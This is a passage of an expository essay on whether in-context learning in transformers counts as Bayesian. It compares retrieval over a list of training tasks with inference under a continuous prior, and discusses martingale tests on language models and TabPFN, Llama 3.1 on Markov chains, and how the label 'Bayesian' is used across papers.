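For a network trained on uniformly drawn biases, the method gave a nearly flat prior. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the sampled biases closely followed the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18. For Markov chains, the researchers estimate a transition matrix from the counts in each completed sequence, and for regression they fit the weights by least squares.

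The paper argues that comparing forecasts is fragile, because different posteriors can have the same mean and hence the same next-symbol forecast. This is true of any single forecast, but two different priors on a coin's bias can't give the same forecasts after every possible context. Multiplying successive forecasts gives the probability of every sequence, and by de Finetti's theorem those probabilities determine the prior. Sampling therefore adds no information to a complete set of forecasts, but it summarises them in a form that makes a list easy to recognise.

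The researchers applied the method to networks trained on lists of urns, regression tasks and ten-state Markov chains. With 8 urns, 8 regression tasks or 4 chains, the recovered prior matched the training list rather than the distribution they had drawn it from. For prompts from listed tasks, the recovered posterior matched the retrieval posterior, though less clearly for Markov chains. Longer lists moved it towards the inference posterior. The method also reproduced transience for lists of 32 urns, 32 regression tasks and 8 chains. In the urn experiment, 16 draws were enough to show the effect of a longer list in the posteriors but not in the forecasts.

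These results bear directly on whether a network's prior is discrete or continuous. They are less informative for long lists, partly because the researchers mainly compare distributions by energy distance, which is calculated from average distances between samples. The squared energy distance between a list of N random draws and the distribution they came from is on average 1/N of the typical distance between two draws, in any number of dimensions. With 2,048 chains, the list and the Dirichlet prior are almost identical by this measure, but the predictors that use them as priors differ in total loss by more than 80 bits on 400 symbols from a listed chain.

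A posterior can separate them better, but only if the prompt is long enough. The Markov prompts have eight symbols, which give less than 4 bits of information about the chain. Picking out one of 2,048 chains takes 11 bits, so both posteriors are still very broad. Prompts of a few hundred symbols would be a much stronger test, because the retrieval posterior would then concentrate on a single chain.

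The method gave no clear answer for the network trained on 8 regression tasks when the prompt came from a new task. The recovered posterior matched neither retrieval nor inference. The researchers offer two explanations and can't decide between them. The network may have a posterior that differs from both for such prompts, or its forecasts may not correspond to any posterior, in which case the samples don't represent one.

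A network that always weights retrieval and inference equally illustrates the second explanation. With the two-coin list, it would forecast heads with probability 0.7 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. When it continues the sequence, about 70% of the sampled tosses are heads, which raises the inference estimate. After 900 sampled tosses, its forecast has risen to about 0.77 on average, although it has received no new data. The task estimate therefore depends on how long the network keeps sampling. A true posterior predictive can't drift like this on average, even if its prior combines a list with a continuous distribution.

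### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) looked for this kind of drift in large language models by testing the martingale property, which requires that a model's forecast stay the same on average when the model extends the context with its own samples.

After the tosses 1, 1, 0, 1, the uniform prior forecasts another 1 with probability 2/3. If the next toss is 1, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is 0, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

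$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac57+\tfrac13\times\tfrac47=\tfrac23 .$$

Under the prior on the biases 0.2 and 0.8, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.765. Another 1 raises it to 0.791 and a 0 lowers it to 0.680, and the average of these, weighted by the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 0, is again 0.765. Retrieval and inference both pass the test exactly, so the test can show that a model isn't Bayesian in this sense but can't distinguish a discrete prior from a continuous one.

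The martingale property applies to exchangeable data, where the order of the observations doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. After 50 patients, the company uses a language model to simulate the rest and decide whether to stop early. If the model lacks this property, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last, even though the order is irrelevant.

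They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three synthetic experiments with known data-generating processes. The martingale property held for short continuations, but in some settings the forecasts drifted over longer ones. The distribution of parameters estimated from the continuations also differed from that of a reference Bayesian model, and uncertainty didn't fall with more data as Bayesian learning predicts. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

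Every next-symbol predictor defines a probability for each sequence, and its forecasts are conditional probabilities under that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a model which fails the test is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". Failing shows that the distribution isn't exchangeable. A Bayesian predictor can fail too, if its prior includes Markov chains or coins whose bias changes. Such a prior might be sensible for a model trained on text, where order nearly always matters, but it is a poor one for the drug trial.

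How fast uncertainty should fall depends on the prior. Under a continuous uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation after 100 tosses of a coin with bias 0.8 is about 0.04, and it falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tosses. Under a discrete prior that allows only 0.2 and 0.8, the odds in favour of the right bias typically reach 4⁶⁰ after 100 tosses, which leaves almost no uncertainty. Researchers could compare the measured rate with both patterns, because a mismatch with one reference model may mean only that the language model has a different prior.

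Later work applied similar tests to TabPFN, a transformer trained with the method of Müller and colleagues to predict missing values in tables. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* summarises the results. Nagler and Rügamer (2025) found that TabPFN also lacks the martingale property. Ng and colleagues (2026) found that it violates even a weaker version, which only requires the drift to vanish eventually, but that its uncertainty estimates remained stable and had close to the intended coverage. Fortini and colleagues tried to check another weaker condition, but their result for TabPFN was inconclusive because the check would require too much sampling.

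TabPFN's training data are exchangeable by design, so an unusual prior learned from text can't explain why it fails the martingale test. Imperfect training must be enough to break the martingale property. The same may be true of the language models that Falck and colleagues tested, since small errors can accumulate when a model keeps extending its own context. If so, a model could fail the test and still make good approximate Bayesian forecasts over short contexts. Those language models are now several generations old, and according to the 2026 paper on predictive Monte Carlo, it is unknown whether the method would work on large language models.

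### Markov chains in Llama 3.1

Park and colleagues gave sequences from their ten-state chains to three sizes of the 2024 language model Llama 3.1. They wrote the states as digits separated by commas and considered only the model's probabilities for the ten digits. They estimated a transition matrix from 300 sequences and compared it with the true one, as they had done for their small networks.

When the prompt didn't mention Markov chains, the models' KL divergence from the truth was lower than that of unigram inference, which uses only digit frequencies, but higher than that of bigram inference. Nobody had trained the models specifically for this task. The 405-billion-parameter model did best, followed by the 70-billion and 8-billion ones. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence was Markovian, and that the next state depended only on the current one, improved its forecasts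 considerably.

The experiment gives evidence about which statistics Llama uses, but hardly any about its prior. A divergence that falls between those of the two algorithms could come from a mixture of them, or from bigram counts with a pseudo-count that is much too large. The instructions might have their effect by shifting weight towards Markov chains within a broad prior, or only by helping the model find the relevant part of the prompt. Park and colleagues suggest applying their decomposition into algorithms to Llama's forecasts, but had not yet done so.

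One could learn more about the prior from the probabilities of digits that haven't yet followed the current one. After 40 visits to a state, these probabilities are about eight times as high with a pseudo-count of 1 as with 0.1. Repeating the test with chains whose rows come from different Dirichlet distributions would show whether the model always uses the same smoothing or adjusts it to the context. If it adjusts, that would suggest a prior over the pseudo-count itself, like the mixtures that Good recommended.

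Such a test would assume a continuous prior. Testing for retrieval would require a competing task that was very common in the model's training data, as in Lin and Lee's experiment, where GPT-4 at first tended to use ordinary addition rather than the altered rule. For most prompts, the ideal forecast is unknown. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because the network then has no exact predictor to match.

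## Does calling both Bayesian clarify the difference or blur it?

The label "Bayesian" is useful when the prior is stated. "Bayesian for the training list" and "Bayesian for the task distribution" each specify one predictor, which gives a definite forecast after every context. "Bayesian" alone barely narrows down which predictor is meant, and some of the confusion in this literature comes from papers that leave the prior unstated.

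### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call their networks above the threshold non-Bayesian with respect to the list of training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* calls the same behavior Bayes-optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from. Both descriptions are correct. The later paper proposes asking under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is.

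The title of the Raventós paper leaves out the qualification, and so does its section on related work, where the ability to learn new tasks "cannot be fully explained by Bayesian inference". Park and colleagues use "Bayesian" in both senses. They call both retrieval and inference Bayesian in a footnote, but in their appendix they list "non-Bayesian" in-context learning among the results they reproduce and call bigram retrieval "a Bayesian circuit", which suggests that bigram inference is not Bayesian.

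Another experiment by Raventós and colleagues shows how little the word "Bayesian" describes the network itself. They compared networks trained on finite lists of tasks with a network trained on a new weight vector for every sequence. For long lists, the training loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights, so they lie in the same basin. For lists shorter than 2¹³ tasks, the loss rises sharply along that line. Two networks can therefore have similar weights and make nearly the same forecasts, yet one counts as Bayesian and the other as non-Bayesian, because the label depends on how a network compares with its training data.

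Naming the two priors settles this part of the dispute, but it doesn't explain why a network would learn ridge regression when training on a finite list of tasks rewards retrieval. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the cause is some form of implicit regularization, a tendency of training to favour certain solutions without an explicit penalty. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* attributes the result to a preference for simple predictors, which it treats as a second prior, and cautiously concludes from this that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. This is a much stronger claim than the one about ridge regression, because no experimenter chose the second prior.

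### Forecasts between two listed tasks

A stated prior also gives predictions for tasks that were not in the network's training set. Raventós and colleagues tested regression tasks that lie between two training tasks. They moved the weight vector in steps from the direction of one training task's vector to that of the other, keeping its length fixed at the average of the two vectors' lengths.

The two priors imply different error curves along this path. Ridge regression has the same expected error everywhere on it, because neither its prior nor the inputs favour any direction. Retrieval should do best near the ends and worst in the middle. Suppose the two listed vectors are perpendicular and each has squared length 8, the average for eight weights. The vector halfway along the path has a squared distance of 4.7 from each. If retrieval returns one of them, its average squared error is 4.7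 plus the noise, compared with 8 plus the noise for always predicting zero.

With 32 training tasks, the network's error followed the retrieval curve along the whole path. With 1,024 tasks, the network did better than retrieval but worse than ridge regression in the middle of the path. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression even there.

The common formula also shows that several groups of researchers were studying the same pair of predictors under different names. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* matches the discrete and continuous priors, respectively, to "in-weights" and "in-context" learning in work on classification, to dMMSE and ridge regression in work on linear tasks, and to retrieval and inference in work on sequences. The classification terms are especially confusing alongside the others because they reserve "in-context learning" for one of the two predictors.

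### How much the word rules out

The most serious objection to the label is that every predictor satisfies it. Take any rule q that gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and multiply its successive forecasts:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}q(x_s\mid x_1,\dots,x_{s-1}) .$$

Multiplying the forecasts of any next-symbol predictor q along a sequence gives a probability distribution P over sequences, and the conditional probabilities of P are q's forecasts. If a prior puts all its probability on P, no evidence can change it, so the posterior predictive is q. In this sense, a network that predicts B after every context is Bayesian. So is unigram retrieval, although no prior on transition matrices produces its forecasts.

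The label therefore has content only if it comes with restrictions on the prior. We can count how much each restriction leaves open for ten coin tosses:

| What we assume about the predictor | Numbers left to choose |
| --- | --- |
| It gives some probability to every sequence | 1,023 |
| The order of the tosses doesn't matter | 10 |
| It has a symmetric Dirichlet prior with an unknown pseudo-count | 1 |
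| It has a uniform prior on the bias | 0 |
| It gives equal probability to the biases 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |

The probabilities of the 2¹⁰ possible sequences of ten tosses must sum to one, which leaves 1,023 free parameters. If order doesn't matter, we need only the probabilities of the eleven possible numbers of heads, which also sum to one, leaving ten free parameters. The martingale test for language models concerns the second row. The comparisons with retrieval and inference concern the last two rows, where a single wrong forecast refutes the claim.

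Feder and Urbanke work in those last rows. They call the exact Bayesian predictor a falsifiable reference, because the family of sources and the prior fix its forecasts before anyone trains a network. In their test with randomly relabelled pairs of coordinates, for example, a predictor that assumes two separate chains must keep an excess loss of

$$R_\infty=h_1+h_2-h_{12}$$

bits per symbol. Here h₁ and h₂ are the lowest average losses from predicting each coordinate, as the network reads it, from its own previous value, and h₁₂ is the lowest average loss from predicting the pair from the previous pair.

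For sources whose rows came from the flat prior, this formula gives 0.966 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's excess loss was 1.039 bits and the transformer's was 1.040. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, because no part of the formula was fitted to the network and the formula describes a source outside the network's training family.

Calling the network Bayesian constrains its forecasts less in the two-stage experiment. The experimenter knows both priors in advance but not which one the network will resemble. A researcher who picks the prior after seeing the forecasts can choose between two, and one who allows any weighted average of the two predictors can fit a separate weight to each network. Both approaches still rule out almost every possible set of forecasts, but they make a correct theory of when each prior applies much more important than the word "Bayesian".

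### Stored tasks and a summary of them

A list of training tasks is stored data, while a Dirichlet distribution summarizes how the tasks vary. Calling both priors can hide how differently they respond to further training.

Adding one chain to a training list of 2,048 ten-state chains greatly improves a retrieval predictor's predictions for the new chain and barely changes them for the others. Its excess loss on 400 symbols from the new chain falls from at least 200 bits to about 11.

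A predictor could instead use the same chains only to estimate the pseudo-count of a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. The 20,480 rows of the original list determine the pseudo-count to within about 0.003. Ten more rows typically change the estimate by less than 0.0001, and the excess loss on the new chain stays at about 95 bits. For anyone who wants to know whether a network has learned something about one particular training task, this difference between the predictors matters far more than the formula they share.

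A hierarchical model separates the two kinds of knowledge. The learner treats the tasks it has seen as data and estimates the distribution they came from, so it learns the prior for the next task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* notes that cognitive scientists have long used such models to explain how people learn to learn. In these terms, the inference predictor uses what the tasks have in common, and the retrieval predictor also assumes that the same tasks will recur.

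The same papers also use "prior" in other senses, which makes the problem worse. Park and colleagues use it for the probability of picking each training chain. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also uses it for how strongly a network favors each predictor before training. Feder and Urbanke describe a transformer's architecture as a prior over predictors, so a more complex Bayesian predictor is harder to learn in training, much as a more complex new source is harder for that predictor to learn. "The network has a strong prior" could therefore mean that it assigns high probability to certain tasks or that it learns certain algorithms easily.

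### What a network computes and how

Retrieval adds up forecasts from a list, while bigram inference counts transitions in the context. The standard defence of calling both Bayesian, even if the computations are unrelated, comes from David Marr, who studied vision. He separated what a system computes, and why, from the representations and steps it uses. A posterior predictive specifies only the first of these.

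That reply is correct, but retrieval and inference also differ in what they compute. For a coin with bias 0.6, a predictor whose prior includes only the biases 0.2 and 0.8 keeps making a large error that the count formula doesn't make. We can state this difference by comparing the forecasts, without describing the steps that produce them.

Marr's distinction matters more in the opposite case, where different steps lead to nearly the same forecasts. Suppose the possible biases are the 19 values 0.05, 0.10, and so on up to 0.95, all equally likely. After the tosses 1, 1, 0, 1, averaging over these biases gives another 1 a probability of 0.665, and the count formula gives 0.667. It would be very hard to tell from a network's forecasts whether it stored the 19 biases or only counted.

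Naming the prior therefore classifies a network's forecasts, whereas "retrieval" and "inference", taken literally, classify the procedures that produce them. For ten-state chains the two classifications agree, because a list of matrices that could imitate the Dirichlet prior over 400 symbols would be far too long to store. For coins and two-state chains they can disagree. In Park and colleagues' two-state experiments, for example, the evidence for bigram inference is weak, and the network may well be looking up matrices even though its forecasts fit either prior.

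*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* deliberately addresses only the first of Marr's questions. It suggests that we may be able to understand how transformers generalise just by looking at the structure of the data and assuming a nearly optimal learner with a preference for simplicity and a limited ability to learn from each example. It leaves to future work how training produces the trade-off between loss and complexity and how a trained network weights its predictors.

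### The same argument about people

Psychologists had a similar argument about Bayesian models of human thought. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticize attempts to explain behavior from rational principles alone, without reference to mental or neural processes. They compare this approach with behaviorism, which also set mechanisms aside. They argue that Bayesian inference itself is "conceptually trivial" and that the strong assumptions are in the set of hypotheses and the approximations a modeler chooses.

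Some of Jones and Love's complaints don't apply to small transformers. They object that modellers generally don't base their assumptions about the environment on measurement, but Park and colleagues wrote the program that generates their chains. They also object that modellers rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task, but that comparison is the main experiment in research on retrieval and inference. They say Bayesian models mostly ignore data about the process, but researchers can get such data from the network's weights and attention patterns.

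These advantages disappear for a large language model answering an ordinary prompt, because it was trained on text with no known list of tasks.

Jones and Love's complaint that many Bayesian models restate existing theories of the mechanism does apply to bigram inference once the prior has little influence. After 205 heads in 256 tosses, a pseudo-count of 1 gives a forecast of 0.7984 and a pseudo-count of 0.5 gives 0.7996. Using one when the other is right adds an average loss of about six millionths of a bit per toss. At that point the observed frequency explains the forecast, and calling the predictor Bayesian adds almost nothing. The objection is weaker for ten-state chains, where the prior still has a weight of one fifth after 400 symbols.

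A continuous prior over task parameters has less influence as the context grows, but a discrete prior limits retrieval to the listed tasks however long the context is. The discrete prior therefore continues to explain retrieval's errors on novel tasks, so the Bayesian description remains useful for retrieval even when long contexts make it nearly redundant for inference over continuous parameters.

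The complaint about hidden assumptions applies best to the account of training. Its hypothesis set contains two predictors, chosen because trained networks resemble them, and its measure of complexity needed a correction in some of the classification experiments. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on Jones and Love, criticises a general tendency to describe human judgments as rational and optimal after the data are known. The same criticism applies to calling a network's use of ridge regression rational, because the result came before the explanation. It applies only partly, however, because the account also makes new predictions, such as how the time to transience grows with the length of the list.

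*Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011), another commentary, agrees that Bayesian models should take account of processes but rejects a choice between abstract and more detailed research, because the detailed work depends on the abstract work. The study of transformers supports this view. Park and colleagues could search for matrix rows in individual neurons because the retrieval formula requires a stored list, and they could interpret evenly spread attention because the formula gives every transition equal weight.

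### When a network returns to retrieval

A network that learns inference and later goes back to retrieval is a good test of the label "Bayesian", because the training data stay the same while the behavior changes. Suppose we train it on 64 ten-state chains and test it on contexts of 400 symbols.

Once we know that the network has changed from one predictor to the other, we can use the two priors to predict how its loss will change. Its total excess loss on a typical listed chain should fall from about 95 bits to about 6. On a novel chain, its excess loss late in the context should rise from about 0.12 bits per symbol to about 0.9. A single change of prior explains both the improvement on listed chains and the deterioration on novel ones, which might otherwise look like two separate events.

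The priors over tasks don't explain why the change happens or when. For that we need the account of training in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, in which evidence for retrieval accumulates until it outweighs a penalty for complexity. The same formula also determines how abrupt the change should be. Write C for the complexity penalty and S* for the training step at which the two predictors have equal weight. The log odds in favour of retrieval at step S are then

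$$\eta=C\left[\left(\frac{S}{S^*}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1\right] ,$$

where α describes how slowly the network learns from further data. The weight on retrieval rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as η goes from −ln 9 to ln 9, so the ratio of the two training times is

$$\frac{S_{0.9}}{S_{0.1}}=\left(\frac{C+\ln 9}{C-\ln 9}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

With α = 0.5, the ratio is 2.4 if C is 10 and 1.2 if C is 50. The formula applies only when C is larger than ln 9. Longer lists have a larger C, so their return to retrieval should come later but be more abrupt relative to how long it takes to begin.

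The experimenters confirmed part of this for urns. The curvature of the relative distance, or how quickly its rate of change varies, was greatest near the predicted boundary between the two predictors. Comparing the ratios for different list lengths would be a stricter test, because the same C would have to fit both when the change happens and how abrupt it is.

Passing that test still wouldn't show that training carries out Bayesian updating. According to the paper's appendix, η plays the role of a free energy, which physicists use to describe how a material changes from one state to another. Someone could derive similar curves from competition between two states without mentioning a posterior. Park and colleagues explain the return without Bayes' rule, as the slow replacement of one algorithm by another that has a lower training loss but may be harder to represent. They describe this replacement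 as limited mostly by data, and they think the earlier change from single symbols to pairs is limited by optimization. The main advantage of the Bayesian account is its equation for how the timing depends on the list.

Calling both Bayesian also doesn't explain why the model loses the ability to infer new tasks. A prior that combined the list of training tasks with a small probability of new ones would keep that ability and predict almost as well on the training tasks.

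The words "retrieval" and "inference" are more useful here because they suggest a test. If the network retrieves, it must store something about each chain, so damaging the neurons that match one chain should harm forecasts for that chain more than for the others. If it uses bigram inference, the same damage shouldn't affect that chain more than the others. The posterior predictive doesn't imply either result.

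These terms also describe behavior that the Bayesian formulas don't. Park and colleagues describe networks that read a shuffled context from a listed chain. With a short context, unigram retrieval can still find the right chain, since shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol occurs. With a longer context, the network relies more on bigram inference and estimates the wrong matrix from the shuffled pairs, so more context makes its forecasts worse. This is easy to explain with the algorithms, even though unigram retrieval isn't a posterior predictive for Markov chains under any prior.

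Both predictors use prior information and infer from the context, as their formulas show, so the words "retrieval" and "inference" also mislead if taken too literally. Retrieval has to infer which listed chain produced the context, and after only a few symbols it averages over many of them. Bigram inference relies on pseudo-counts that come from training or from the design of the network.

Neither vocabulary is enough to determine whether a network keeps an unused mechanism for inference after it returns to retrieval. Briefly retraining the network on new chains might help answer this. If the mechanism is still there, accuracy on novel chains should recover much faster than it first developed.
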